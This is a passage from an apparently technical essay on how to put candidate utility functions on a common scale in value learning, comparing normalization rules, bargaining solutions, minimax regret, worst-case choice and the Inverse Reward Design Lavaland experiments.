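The simplest convention gives certain outcomes the same utilities under every candidate utility function. Braziunas and Boutilier assign the best outcome a utility of 1 and the worst a utility of 0. For one user with one utility function, this choice has no effect on decisions. Fleurbaey and Zuber point out that the standard gamble already produces such numbers, but using them to compare people requires a further assumption. Averaging over candidate utility functions requires the same assumption. Chajewska and colleagues anchored the scale on the patient's own death because the worst outcome on an ordinary list may be much worse for one patient than for another.

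In his 2003 paper, Boutilier used the foundational axioms of decision theory to examine when expected expected utility leads to sensible decisions, and what this means for eliciting preferences. He had already warned, in a footnote to *A POMDP Formulation of Preference Elicitation Problems* (2002), that averaging expected utility over possible utility functions makes sense only under certain "calibration assumptions". He suggested that uneasy readers think of utility as expected monetary value. The main text keeps all utilities between 0 and 1 "for convenience".

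An example from the 2002 paper shows how much the choice of scale can matter. Six outcomes form a circle, and the user likes two neighbouring ones, but the system considers all six possible pairs equally likely. She values the outcomes she likes at about 0.95 and the others at about 0.05. A seventh, safe outcome is worth about 0.75 to her whichever pair she likes. If the system gambles on a pair, it gets either outcome with equal probability, for an average utility of 0.35, so it takes the safe outcome. But if the utilities in one candidate utility function were more than 13 times as large, the system would gamble on that candidate's favourite pair.

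The choice of reference outcome can matter even more. Suppose average and total utilitarianism agree about worlds with one person. In a world of eight billion people, raising everyone's wellbeing by one unit then counts eight billion times as much under total utilitarianism as under average utilitarianism, so total utilitarianism will determine the answer to almost every question about population even if we consider it improbable. If we instead assume that the theories agree about worlds with 10¹⁰⁰ people, average utilitarianism will determine almost everything.

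### The two-envelopes problem

In the two-envelopes problem, one envelope contains twice as much money as the other, and you pick one at random. If yours contains x, the other seems equally likely to contain 2x or x/2, which averages 1.25x, so you should apparently switch. But by the same argument, you should then switch back. The mistake is that x stands for different amounts in the two cases. If the envelopes contain $10 and $20, you are equally likely to gain or lose $10 by switching, so the average gain is zero.

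The same reversal can happen with candidate utility functions. Suppose an assistant can give a user an extra day of holiday by the sea or in the mountains. A day at home has utility 0. Under candidate 1, a mountain day is worth twice as much as a sea day, and under candidate 2 it is worth half as much. Each candidate has probability 0.5.

| | Sea day fixed at 1 | Mountain day fixed at 1 |
|---|---|---|
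| Candidate 1 | Sea 1, mountains 2 | Sea 0.5, mountains 1 |
| Candidate 2 | Sea 1, mountains 0.5 | Sea 2, mountains 1 |
| Average | Sea 1, mountains 1.25 | Sea 1.25, mountains 1 |

The assistant chooses the mountains if it fixes the value of a sea day, and the sea if it fixes the value of a mountain day. Moving from the first column to the second halves candidate 1's utilities and doubles candidate 2's, so candidate 2's weight relative to candidate 1 quadruples. In the envelope problem, the gain and the loss are equal when measured in dollars. The candidate utility functions have no such common unit unless the designer supplies one.

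Some people reply that the unit should be the good we know better. Suppose the user has spent every summer by the sea and has never seen a mountain. She knows what a sea day is worth to her but not how a mountain day would compare, so it is reasonable to fix the sea day at 1 and choose the mountains. The same reasoning would apply to Garrabrant's example, in which a human life is equally likely to be worth the same as a chicken's life or a million times as much. We know our own experiences directly and are unsure what chickens experience, so human life should be the unit, and a chicken's life is worth about half a human life on average.

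This reply works when the user herself is unsure, as with a place she has never seen. But if she knows both places well and only the assistant is unsure which she prefers, neither place is better known than the other. The problem also returns with two well-known goods whose relative value is uncertain, such as enjoying a holiday and achieving something at work.

A reference good also works badly if it has little value under one of the candidates. If a mountain day were worth only 0.01 of a sea day under candidate 2, fixing the mountain day at 1 would give the sea day an average value of (0.5 + 100)/2 = 50.25. Fixing the sea day at 1 would give the mountain day an average of 1.005, almost equal to the sea day's 1. If a mountain day were worth nothing under candidate 2, it could not serve as the unit.

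### Statistical rules

Instead of picking a reference good, a designer can measure how widely each candidate's utilities are spread over a set of options, then divide by that spread. If the spreads are s₁ and s₂, the system chooses the action a with the highest value of

p₁ × U₁(a) / s₁ + p₂ × U₂(a) / s₂.

The rules differ in how they measure the spread:

- **Range:** the highest utility minus the lowest.
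- **Mean-to-maximum:** the highest utility minus the mean.
- **Minimum-to-mean:** the mean minus the lowest utility.
- **Variance:** the standard deviation, which is the square root of the average of (u(a) − mean)². Equal standard deviations mean equal variances.
- **Mean difference:** the average of |u(a) − u(b)| when someone draws a and b independently from the options.

Dividing each candidate utility function by its range gives it a spread of 1 from worst to best. A candidate's loudness, as Fallenstein and Stiennon define it, then equals its probability. In the holiday example, the sea and the mountains tie at 0.75 under this scaling, and staying at home is the worst option.

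An example with four options shows how the rules can disagree. Candidate 1 gives them utilities of (1, 0, 0, 0), so the user wants the first option and is indifferent between the rest. Candidate 2 gives them (0, 1, 1, 0), so she wants the second or third. If candidate 1 has probability p, the first option scores p/s₁ after normalization, the second and third each score (1 − p)/s₂, and the fourth scores 0. The first option therefore scores highest if p > s₁ / (s₁ + s₂).

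For example, candidate 1 has a mean of 0.25 and a standard deviation of √(0.25 × 0.75) = 0.433. Candidate 2 has a mean of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 0.5. Under the variance rule, the first option wins if p is greater than 0.433/0.933 = 0.464. The last column below shows what happens if we add an exact copy of the fourth option, which neither candidate values.

| Rule | s₁ | s₂ | First option wins if p exceeds | After duplicating the fourth option |
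|---|---|---|---|---|
| Range | 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Mean-to-maximum | 0.75 | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.571 |
| Minimum-to-mean | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.333 | 0.333 |
| Variance | 0.433 | 0.5 | 0.464 | 0.449 |
| Mean difference | 0.375 | 0.5 | 0.429 | 0.4 |

At a probability of 0.55, the assistant chooses the first option under every rule except mean-to-maximum. At 0.455, an assistant that uses the variance rule chooses the second or third option when there are four options, but the first when there are five, even though the fifth only duplicates an option the user doesn't want.

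### The case for variance

The philosopher Ted Lockhart proposed a range rule for combining moral theories. Sen mentioned a version of minimum-to-mean, and Andrew Sepielli mentioned mean-to-maximum, mainly to argue that the range rule was arbitrary. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues think one can do better than an arbitrary choice. They start from a principle of "equal say", which requires equally probable theories to have, in some sense, equal influence on decisions, and give two arguments that this principle favours scaling by variance.

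Their first argument is geometric. With two options, we can draw each candidate as a point whose coordinates are the options' utilities. A candidate on the diagonal, where the two utilities are equal, has no influence on the choice, so we can measure a candidate's influence by its distance from the diagonal. For example, a candidate with utilities of −4 and 1 is five times as far from the diagonal as one with utilities of 3 and 4. For any fixed number of options, this distance is proportional to the standard deviation, so giving all candidates the same distance gives them the same variance.

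The result depends on measuring distance along a straight line. If we instead measure it by the largest change in any single coordinate, the same argument supports the range rule. If we add up the changes in all the coordinates, the argument supports equalizing the average distance from the median. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues acknowledge that straight-line distance isn't obviously correct here, though it has the advantage of treating all directions alike.

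The other argument comes from the study of voting. Suppose we raise a candidate's probability by a tiny amount. This can change the order of two options, a and b, only if their total scores were almost equal. The chance of a change is proportional to |u(a) − u(b)|, the gap between the options under that candidate. If the order changes, the gain under that candidate is also |u(a) − u(b)|. The expected gain is therefore proportional to (u(a) − u(b))², and its average over all pairs is proportional to twice the variance of u. Equalizing the variance gives each candidate the same expected gain from a little extra probability.

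This derivation assumes that we begin in near-total ignorance, with no option more likely than another to turn out best. It also takes into account how much each changed decision matters. If equal influence meant only an equal chance of changing the decision, the same steps would lead to the mean difference rule. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues prefer to include the size of the gains, and they favour variance because both arguments, in what they consider the most natural form of each, support it.

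They also use examples against the other rules. In one, Sophie gives a 1 percent probability to a moral theory that absolutely forbids lying, and 99 percent to a form of utilitarianism whose best outcome is ten billion happy lives and whose worst is ten billion lives of agony. A murderer comes to her door, and she can save her family by lying. Under the range rule, lying is as bad on the first theory as moving from the best outcome to the worst on the second. If her family has four members and each life saved counts as one happy life, saving them is worth only 4 parts in 20 billion of utilitarianism's range. The range rule therefore implies that Sophie should tell the truth, even if her probability for the absolute ban were only one in a hundred million.

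The variance rule reduces this problem because a few extreme options affect the standard deviation less than they affect the range. Suppose there are 1,000 options. One theory puts half of them at 0 and half at 1. Another puts 499 at 0, 499 at 1, one at 100 and one at −100. Under the range rule, the step from 0 to 1 counts 200 times as much on the first theory as on the second. The standard deviations are 0.5 and 4.5, so under the variance rule the same step counts only 9 times as much.

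The mean-to-maximum and minimum-to-mean rules have a different fault. They treat a candidate and its mirror image differently. Suppose a candidate gives four options utilities of (1, 0, 0, 0), and its mirror image gives them (−1, 0, 0, 0). The distance from the mean to the maximum is 0.75 for the first and 0.25 for the second, so the mean-to-maximum rule gives avoiding the one bad option three times the weight of obtaining the one good option. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues see no reason for this asymmetry.

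### The case for other rules

Stuart Armstrong, who worked on these rules with the same three philosophers, is less definite in *Intertheoretic utility comparison*, where he reports that they found no rule clearly better than the others in every way. He finds the mean-to-maximum rule the most intuitive, because an agent with a single utility function is supposed to move from a random outcome to the best one. The distance from the mean to the maximum is also how much a person who would otherwise choose at random would gain by finding out what she wants.

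Armstrong sees less meaning in the range rule, which compares perfect utopia with perfect dystopia. He doubts that the dystopia should matter, and worries that giving it weight invites extortion. But the range rule has the best formal properties in his comparison:

| Rule | Treats mirror images alike | Unaffected by duplicate options | Unaffected by irrelevant details of the world |
|---|---|---|---|
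| Range | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Mean-to-maximum | No | No | Yes |
| Minimum-to-mean | No | No | Yes |
| Variance | Yes | No | No |
| Mean difference | Yes | No | No |

The last column shows his main worry about variance. Suppose an assistant will face one of two equally likely situations and will know which before it acts. Candidate 1 concerns only what it does in the first situation, and candidate 2 only what it does in the second. Each has the same variance, v, within its own situation. A policy specifies what to do in each situation, so each candidate's variance over all policies is 0.5² × v = 0.25v.

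Now suppose the second situation comes in two equally likely versions, which differ only in the colour of the ink on a document. The assistant can choose a separate action for each version, so the variance of candidate 2 becomes 0.25² × v + 0.25² × v = 0.125v. Its standard deviation falls by a factor of √2, and the variance rule raises candidate 2's weight by 41 percent. A designer who leaves ink colour out of the model therefore gets a different scale from one who includes it. The means, maxima and minima don't change, because each is a probability-weighted sum across situations.

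All the rules also share some defects. Armstrong notes that adding an option nobody would choose can always change the choice between the others, and that misreporting a candidate's utilities can sometimes increase its influence.

### Which options to count

Every statistical rule needs a set of options, and an option that never matters in practice can still change the result. In the earlier three-plan example, A, B and C have utilities of 1, 0 and 0.7 under candidate 1, and 0, 1 and 0.7 under candidate 2. The candidates' probabilities are 0.6 and 0.4, and the range rule selects C. Suppose the designer now adds the disaster from the same example, which has utility 0 under candidate 1 and −9 under candidate 2, and which none of the three plans risks. The range of candidate 2 grows from 1 to 10, so the rescaled utilities of A, B and C under it become 0.9, 1 and 0.97. Plan A now scores 0.6 +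 0.4 × 0.9 = 0.96 and plan C scores 0.42 + 0.4 × 0.97 = 0.81, so the assistant switches to A.

Armstrong avoids the worst of this by applying the rules to the expected utilities of the policies the assistant could follow, instead of to every imaginable outcome. *Intertheoretic utility comparison: outcomes, strategies and utilities* gives a further reason to do so. If an agent can choose only between a guaranteed world and a gamble over many worlds, all that matters about a utility function is its value for the guaranteed world and its expected value for the gamble. A rule that depended on the utility of every world in the gamble would be sensitive to differences that can't affect the choice. But a real assistant could follow many terrible policies that it never would, and these still count towards the range.

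A designer could go further and count only the options in the decision at hand. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues call this a narrow rule, and show that it can lead to cycles. Consider three candidates, with utilities for options A, B and C as follows:

| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Candidate 1 (probability 0.4) | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| Candidate 2 (probability 0.3) | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| Candidate 3 (probability 0.3) | 1 | 2 | 0 |

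With only two options, any narrow rule makes the gap between them the same size for every candidate utility function, so the option preferred by candidates with more total probability wins. B beats A by 0.7 to 0.3, C beats B by 0.7 to 0.3, and A beats C by 0.6 to 0.4. An assistant facing these choices in turn could switch from A to B to C and back to A. If it kept one scale for all three decisions, the averages would be 0.9 for A, 1.0 for B and 1.1 for C, and there would be no cycle.

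A narrow rule also makes every decision equally important under every candidate. It would give a choice between two fonts the same stakes as a choice between two medical treatments. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues therefore prefer a broad rule, which sets the scale once using all the decisions that might arise, weighted by how likely they were before any evidence. They admit the broad rule is much harder to apply, since the designer must know roughly where each option falls among all possible options. They regard it as a standard for what is right, not a practical procedure.

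Weighting the options by probability also helps with duplicates, because the mean and variance stay the same if an option and its copy share the probability that the option had alone. But two designers with different expectations about what the assistant will face will get different scales. And if the designer updates the probabilities as evidence comes in, the scale shifts too, so choices that seemed right when the assistant made them may later seem wrong.

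One commenter on Armstrong's essay suggests replacing the random option with the option that a randomly chosen candidate ranks highest. Adding duplicates or options that no candidate ranks first then doesn't change the scale. However, this counts probability twice in the mean-to-maximum rule. In the four-option example, candidate 1 has an expected utility of p under this random choice, so its distance from the maximum is 1 − p. For candidate 2, the distance is p. Dividing each candidate's probability by its distance gives weights of p/(1 − p) and (1 − p)/p. A candidate with a probability of 0.9 therefore gets 81 times as much weight as one with a probability of 0.1, instead of 9 times. Each candidate's scale also depends on the other candidates, as it does in bargaining solutions.

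### Candidates that care about almost nothing

Dividing by the spread can give a trivial preference a lot of weight. Suppose that under candidate 1 the user's health is at stake, while under candidate 2 she cares only whether the icons on her screen are blue or green. The range rule makes the gap between blue and green icons as large as the gap between her best and worst possible health. If she were indifferent about the icons too, candidate 2 would have no spread and the rules would set it aside, so this one preference takes it from no influence to full influence.

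The effect is limited to decisions that involve the icons, because candidate 2 assigns equal utility to the options in every other decision. Whether the effect is a mistake depends on whether a true scale exists. Someone who thinks the user's feelings supply one can say that she cares less about icons than about health. But if preference strengths cannot be compared across candidates, there is no basis for calling the preference about icons weak, because it is her strongest preference under candidate 2.

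The principle of equal say faces a similar objection, which Cotton-Barratt and colleagues discuss. Unlike people, theories can't be treated unfairly, so perhaps a theory should have little influence if little is at stake under it. They reply that it is dangerous to give theories more influence when more is at stake under them. Suppose someone is 99.9999 percent sure of utilitarianism and gives the remaining probability to a theory on which only a benefit as great as saving 10¹⁰⁰ lives could justify a lie. If the two theories agree on the value of a life, then under this policy she should refuse to lie even to save billions of people.

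### Unit-length weights

Many Bayesian methods for learning rewards describe each option by several features and take its reward to be a weighted sum of them. They set the scale by requiring the list of weights to have length 1, where the length is the square root of the sum of the squared weights. For example, weights of 0.6 and 0.8 have length √(0.36 + 0.64) = 1. The requirement, which looks purely technical, removes the arbitrary multiplier from each candidate reward function and so puts them all on a common scale.

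That scale depends on the units of the features. Suppose the features of a route are a comfort score and the hours saved. Candidate 1 has weights of 0.6 and 0.8, and candidate 2 has weights of 1 and 0. If the designer measures time in minutes instead, the same preferences under candidate 1 need weights of 0.6 and 0.8/60 = 0.013. These have a length of 0.6, so restoring the length to 1 multiplies every reward under candidate 1 by 1.67. Candidate 2 stays the same. An assistant that averages over the two could change its choice because the designer switched from hours to minutes.

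Rescaling the features so that each has the same variance across the options solves this problem. If the features are also uncorrelated, the variance of the reward is proportional to the sum of the squared weights. Weights of length 1 then give every candidate the same variance, so the method is equivalent to the variance rule and also depends on which options the designer counts. If the features are correlated, weights of length 1 can give candidates different variances, and the two rules are no longer equivalent.

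Requiring the weights to add up to one, as *The Missing Coefficients* does, gives yet another scale. Weights of (1, 0) and (0.5, 0.5) both add up to one, but their lengths are 1 and 0.71. Rescaling both candidates to length one would make the balanced candidate count 41 percent more relative to the other.

### A fixed value for money

The commenter on Armstrong's essay who suggested using a random candidate utility function's favourite option also proposed giving one dollar the same value under every candidate. The main advantage is that utopias, dystopias and other remote possibilities no longer affect the scale. Boutilier's suggestion to read utility as expected monetary value has the same effect. In an example from his 2002 paper, an agent bids for goods in four auctions on a user's behalf and subtracts the price of each purchase from the user's utility for the goods. The candidates then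 share a unit, because the same price lowers utility by the same amount under all of them.

Fleurbaey and Zuber make a related proposal for comparing people. They object that the 0–1 scale has no natural upper end when more consumption is always better. Suppose an assistant is unsure how a user values income. If x is her yearly income in thousands of dollars, her utility is x under candidate 1 and √x under candidate 2, so she is more averse to risk under candidate 2. If the scale runs from an income of $0 to $100,000, an extra dollar is equally valuable under both candidates when she earns $25,000. If the scale runs to $400,000, an extra dollar is equally valuable when she earns $100,000. So if she earns $50,000, which candidate gives an extra dollar more value depends on the income chosen as the top of the scale, which she may never earn.

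Fleurbaey and Zuber instead make an extra unit of consumption equally valuable to everyone at the poverty line. If the line is at 16, candidate 2 becomes 8√x, which has a slope of 1 there, like candidate 1. An extra dollar is then worth more under candidate 2 than under candidate 1 below the line, and less above it. Among risk-averse people, anyone below the line has a stronger claim to an extra dollar than anyone above it. This scaling is partly a judgment about fairness when it is applied to people, but its use for candidates is more practical, since the designer can fix the value of a dollar near the user's actual income and doesn't have to choose a best possible outcome.

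Armstrong objects that the value of one dollar reflects only what happens very close to the user's present situation. Two candidates that are nearly identical overall could receive very different weights because they value the next dollar differently. The commenter replies that most real decisions involve small changes. The overall shape of a utility function also constrains the value of the next dollar, because each extra dollar usually adds less than the one before, especially if the user can gamble.

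Money is still a poor unit for a candidate utility function under which the user no longer cares about possessions. The commenter suggests replacing the dollar with a small share of everything she owns, which would help if she still valued her time or her home. The commenter also worries less about such a candidate than about those that dominate under the range rule, because someone with no use for resources is unlikely to ask for many.

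The scale can also become unstable if the designer keeps resetting it. Suppose an assistant divides $100 between two projects. Utility is the logarithm of the money spent on the first project under candidate 1, which has probability 0.6, and on the second project under candidate 2, which has probability 0.4. The assistant starts with $50 for each project. An extra dollar is then equally valuable under both candidates, and the best division is $60 and $40. At that division, an extra dollar adds 1/60 to utility under candidate 1 and 1/40 under candidate 2. To make these equal again, the designer multiplies candidate 1 by 60 and candidate 2 by 40, which changes the best division to $69 and $31. Another reset changes it to $77 and $23, and eventually the first project gets everything.

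The commenter noticed this problem after making the proposal, and still thinks a fixed value for money is sensible for value learning, but not for uncertainty between moral theories. If the designer set the value of a dollar once, based on the user's spending before the assistant acts, the process would stop at $60 and $40. The designer would then have to decide which moment counts as "before", because a user whose income has just doubled would give a different scale than she would have a month earlier.

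## Choosing an action without relying on one scale

A designer who doesn't trust any convention for setting the scale can try replacing the average with another rule. The table shows the results of several such rules for plans A, B and C. Under candidate 1 (probability 0.6), the plans have utilities of 1, 0 and 0.7. Under candidate 2 (probability 0.4), they have utilities of 0, k and 0.7k. The last column shows the choice at k = 1 after subtracting 1 from every utility under candidate 2, which also leaves that candidate's preferences unchanged.

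| Rule | k = 0.2 | k = 1 | k = 5 | k = 1, with 1 subtracted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highest average | A | C | B | C |
| Most probable candidate | A | A | A | A |
| Borda voting | A | A | A | A |
| Weighted Nash product | C | C | C | C |
| Kalai–Smorodinsky | C | C | C | C |
| Minimax regret | A | C | B | C |
| Worst case | C | C | C | B |

The Nash and Kalai–Smorodinsky rules need a fallback, which is what the user gets if the assistant does nothing. The table assumes that the fallback has utility 0 under both candidates before the subtraction, and that the subtraction lowers its utility along with that of every other outcome.

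### Using only the rankings

The simplest rule follows the most probable candidate and ignores the rest. It picks A, and would still pick A if C had a utility of 0.999 under both candidates. Its choice also depends on how the designer counts candidates. If the designer splits candidate 1 into two versions that differ only in which font the user likes, each with a probability of 0.3, then candidate 2 becomes the most probable at 0.4 and the rule picks B.

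Borda voting takes every candidate into account. A plan earns 2 points for coming first under a candidate, 1 for coming second and 0 for coming last, and the assistant weights the points by the candidates' probabilities. Plan A scores 0.6 × 2 = 1.2, plan C scores 0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × 1 = 1, and plan B scores 0.4 × 2 = 0.8.

Borda voting avoids the problem of scale because it uses only rankings, which no multiplier can change. But it also discards information that doesn't depend on k. Under each candidate, the user might value C as much as a 70 percent chance of her favourite plan, or as much as a 99 percent chance. She could reveal which by answering questions about gambles, but Borda voting gives C one point from each candidate in both cases.

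The scores also depend on which plans are on the list. Suppose we add a slightly worse version of C, with a utility of 0.69 under both candidates at k = 1. C then beats two plans under each candidate and scores 2, while A scores 0.6 × 3 = 1.8. Adding a plan the assistant would never choose makes it switch from A to C.

### Multiplying gains instead of adding them

In 1950 the mathematician John Nash proposed a solution for two people who must agree on an outcome or else get a fallback. They choose the outcome with the highest product of gains over the fallback. To apply this to candidates, we can use their probabilities as exponents. If d is the fallback, the assistant maximizes

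(U₁(a) − U₁(d))^p₁ × (U₂(a) − U₂(d))^p₂.

Multiplying candidate 2 by k multiplies every plan's product by k^0.4, so the order of the plans doesn't change. With the fallback at 0, plans A and B both have a product of 0, because each gains nothing under one candidate. C has a product of 0.7 when k is 1, so it wins at every scale. Aziz notes in *Justifications of Welfare Guarantees under Normalized Utilities* that in voting and fair division, too, rescaling someone's utilities can change which outcome has the highest sum or minimum, but not which has the highest product.

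The fallback now has much of the influence on the choice that k had before. Suppose the fallback is the disaster from the earlier example, which has utility 0 under candidate 1 and −9 under candidate 2 when k is 1. Plan A's gains are 1 and 9, for a product of 1 × 9^0.4 = 2.41. Plan C's are 0.7 and 9.7, for a product of 0.7^0.6 × 9.7^0.4 = 2.00. The assistant switches to A because a terrible fallback makes every plan a large gain under candidate 2, so the differences between plans under that candidate matter less. In bargaining between people, someone can gain an advantage in the same way by threatening the other with a worse fallback.

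An improbable candidate can also rule out a plan. If candidate 2's probability falls to 0.001, A still has a product of 0, so the assistant still chooses C. Letting it randomize its choice mostly fixes this, because it then chooses A with 99.7 percent probability and C otherwise.

The product rule in effect chooses a new scale for each decision. For small changes around the chosen plan, maximizing the product is the same as maximizing an average in which each candidate's utilities are divided by the plan's gain under that candidate. At plan C with the fallback at 0, those gains are 0.7 and 0.7k, so the division cancels k. In another decision the gains will differ, and so will the scale. An assistant that uses the rule therefore has no single utility function that explains all its choices.

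The Kalai–Smorodinsky solution, from 1975, looks instead at how much of the possible gain each side gets. *Maximin Relative Improvement*, a 2026 paper on fairness in machine learning, gives the general form: *Maximin Relative Improvement* maximizes the smallest value of

(U(a) − U(d)) / (highest U − U(d))

across the parties. Both the top and the bottom of the fraction contain the scale, so it cancels. Plan C achieves 70 percent of the possible gain under each candidate, while A and B achieve nothing under one of them. But the standard rule has no place for probabilities, so it would still choose C if candidate 1 were 99 percent likely. With more than two parties, it can also select an outcome that another outcome beats for some parties at no cost to the rest.

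The Nash and Kalai–Smorodinsky solutions can differ. Suppose the two candidate utility functions are equally probable, plan A has utilities of 1 and 0, and a new plan F has utilities of 0.5 and 1. The Nash solution is F, which has the highest Nash product. The Kalai–Smorodinsky solution is to choose A with a probability of one third and F otherwise, which achieves two thirds of the possible gain under each candidate. *A metric on solutions of the bargaining problem* (2026) describes the Nash solution as more sensitive to one side's advantage, and cites some experimental evidence that people prefer solutions closer to Kalai–Smorodinsky.

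Other experiments compare the product with the sum. In *Intuitions of Compromise*, Moore, Choi and Levine (2024) asked people in the United States to choose the best compromise among three health proposals that affected three equal groups. When the sum and the product favoured different proposals and participants saw charts of the outcomes, 67 to 76 percent of answers matched the product and 11 to 18 percent matched the sum. Without charts, the figures were 54 and 17 percent. Such cases seem uncommon in practice. The two rules disagreed on 0.7 to 1.5 percent of the items in three existing datasets that Moore and colleagues examined, compared with about 17 percent of scenarios with randomly generated outcomes.

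These results only weakly support using the product in value learning. The participants saw outcomes in common units, such as dollars or days, so they didn't face the problem of a missing scale. They were also judging what is fair to groups of people who all exist. In value learning, at most one candidate utility function is right, and the user has no reason to want a fair compromise with preferences she doesn't have.

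### Minimizing regret

The regret of a plan under a candidate is the utility of the best available plan minus its own. Minimax regret picks the plan whose largest regret, across all candidates, is smallest. In the three-plan example, A has regrets of 0 and k, B has regrets of 1 and 0, and C has regrets of 0.3 and 0.3k. The largest regrets are therefore k for A, 1 for B, and the larger of 0.3 and 0.3k for C. The assistant picks A when k is below 0.3, B when k is above about 3.3, and C in between.

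Minimax regret has almost the same problem as averaging the candidate utility functions. Adding a constant to a candidate doesn't change its regrets, because the constant cancels when we subtract one plan's utility from another's. But the rule still compares regrets under different candidates, which requires a common unit.

In *Constraint-based Optimization and Utility Elicitation using the Minimax Decision Criterion*, Boutilier, Patrascu and colleagues (2006) recommend choosing the option with the smallest maximum regret when software knows only an upper and a lower bound on each utility. An option's maximum regret is the most a user could lose by getting it instead of another option. If the bounds are independent, the most a user could lose by getting x instead of y is y's upper bound minus x's lower bound. In their example, five possible products have maximum regrets of 10, 7, 18, 15 and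 15, so the software recommends the second, which guarantees that the user loses at most 7.

They argue that designers can usually find bounds more easily than probabilities, and that some users want a guarantee. A company buying supplies may not be satisfied with a recommendation that is nearly optimal on average if it could waste a lot of money. However, the bounds come from questions related to standard gambles, so the unit is still the gap between reference outcomes. This is harmless when the loss is measured in money, but it is a convention when the candidate utility functions are different accounts of what someone values.

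Boutilier and colleagues also acknowledge two older criticisms, that the rule is too cautious and that irrelevant options can affect it. To illustrate the second, suppose k is 1 and we add a plan E with utility −1 under candidate 1 and 2 under candidate 2. The largest regrets are now 2 for A, 1 for B, 1.3 for C and 2 for E. The assistant switches from C to B, even though it doesn't choose E. They reply to the first criticism that a few well-chosen questions can usually reduce the regret to a very low level, so the software seldom has to act while a large regret is still possible.

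Using regret is better justified when a single reward function applies throughout, because the regrets then share a unit. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) trains agents in simulated games where the same reward function scores every level and a proxy goal usually earns as much reward as the true one. An adversary picks the levels on which the agent falls furthest short of the best achievable score, so training concentrates on levels where the proxy goal earns less than the true one. In a game called Cheese in the Corner, every regret-based method tested led agents to pursue the true goal when only 1 percent of the original levels distinguished the two goals.

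### Preparing for the worst candidate

Worst-case choice, or maximin, picks the plan whose lowest utility across the candidates is highest. *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories are Underdetermined* (2026) warns that people sometimes confuse it with minimax regret, which compares each result with the best one achievable under the same assumptions. Maximin makes no such comparison, so even adding a constant to one candidate can change which plan it picks. The table shows the worst-case utilities of the three plans when k is 1.

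| Added to candidate 2 | Worst case for A | Worst case for B | Worst case for C | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | −1 | 0 | −0.3 | B |
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.7 | C |
| +1 | 1 | 0 | 0.7 | A |

In each row, the winning plan is the one with the same utility under both candidates. Its worst case equals its utility under every candidate, so another plan can beat it only by being better under all of them. A designer who adds a constant to a candidate utility function for convenience may therefore be choosing the assistant's default plan.

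Setting the reference point doesn't set the scale. Even if the fallback has utility 0 under both candidates, the choice between C and a plan G with utilities of 0.9 and 0.5k still depends on k. When k is 1, C has the better worst case, at 0.7 compared with 0.5 for G. When k is 2, the worst case for C is still 0.7, but the worst case for G rises to 0.9, so G wins.

Under worst-case choice, it may also be best to randomize. If C is unavailable and k is 1, A and B each have a worst case of 0, but a coin toss between them is worth 0.5 under either candidate. *Robust Markov Decision Processes* (2026) proves that randomizing can also be best when a planner faces a set of possible reward functions, and that there may be no single policy that is optimal from every starting state. The best odds also depend on the scale. If k is 3, the assistant should choose A with a probability of 75 percent.

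### Inverse Reward Design

*Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017), a well-known study of robots and lava, ran into the problem of the reference point. It considers a designer who writes a reward function with particular situations in mind and forgets others. The robot treats the written function, called the proxy, as evidence about what she wants rather than as its definition.

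The inference assumes that designers tend to write proxies that lead to good behaviour in the training environment. Let w be the list of weights in a possible true reward function. Let φ be the average amount of each feature, such as steps on grass, that the robot would accumulate by following the proxy in training. The probability that the designer writes this proxy is proportional to

exp(β × w·φ),

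where w·φ is the true reward for that behaviour and β measures how good she is at writing reward functions. The robot then applies Bayes' rule. To do so, it has to compare the proxy with all the others she might have written, which would mean solving a planning problem for each one. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues approximate this in two ways, by sampling some alternative proxies or by treating the proxy's behaviour as if it were β demonstrations from the designer.

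Suppose the training environment contains no lava. The amount of lava in φ is then zero, so the proxy is equally likely whether the true weight on lava is 0 or −10. The robot learns a lot about grass but nothing about lava, even if the proxy gives lava a specific weight.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tested this in a grid world called Lavaland. The training maps were 70 percent dirt and 30 percent grass, and the test maps also had 5 percent lava. They measured how often the robot entered lava, in four versions of the task:

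- **Side effects.** The robot could recognize lava, but the designer had never considered it.
- **Reward hacking.** Two sensors agreed during training. In the test, lava looked like grass to one sensor and like the target to the other.
- **Raw observations.** The robot saw 50 numbers for each cell, without any label for lava. The designer fitted a reward function to 1,000 examples each of dirt, grass and target.
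- **Classifier.** The robot first sorted each cell into dirt, grass or target, and the designer put rewards on those labels.

Robots that followed the proxy literally often entered the lava. Robots that combined the inference with worst-case planning largely avoided it in the first three versions. All the methods did worse in the fourth version, where the classifier could label lava as the target before the robot had evaluated it.

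The appendix explains why the planning rule matters. Maximizing average reward would have wasted the inference, because it amounts to planning with a single reward function, the mean of the candidates. The robot instead sampled several reward functions and planned for the worst of them. But if the designer shifts the features so that one action has a value of zero under every sample, the robot will take that action unless another is better under all of them, just as with plan B above. Since the zero of a feature is usually arbitrary, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tried three reference points:

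- **The starting state.** It has the same reward under every sample, so a very uncertain robot tends to stay where it is.
- **Average behaviour in training.** The robot tries to reproduce the mix of features it would have met there.
- **All possible routes.** From each route's reward, the robot subtracts a quantity that grows with the total reward available under that sample. It then prefers routes that compare well with the alternatives under every sample.

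Average behaviour in training worked best. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues think this is because the training and test maps were similar. They expect the right choice to depend on the situation. A household robot taken to a factory, for example, might find nothing there that resembles its training.

They also compared taking the worst sampled reward function for a whole route with taking it separately at each step. The per-step approach is more pessimistic, because a different reward function can be the worst at each step, but it was much more reliable. With a limited number of samples, it needs each type of terrain to get a low enough reward in at least one sample, whereas the whole-route approach needs a single sample that gives all of them a low enough reward.

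Training gives the robot no information about lava, so the size of the feared penalty depends entirely on the range of weights that the robot's prior allows. Suppose each cell of grass has a weight of −0.2. If the lowest weight the prior allows for lava is −0.1, even a worst-case planner will cross lava to avoid grass. If the lowest is −10, the planner will take a long detour around the lava.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge the main drawback of this caution, which is that the robot avoids an unfamiliar pot of gold as readily as unfamiliar lava. They suggest that the robot could instead use its uncertainty to ask the designer questions.

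### Partial pessimism

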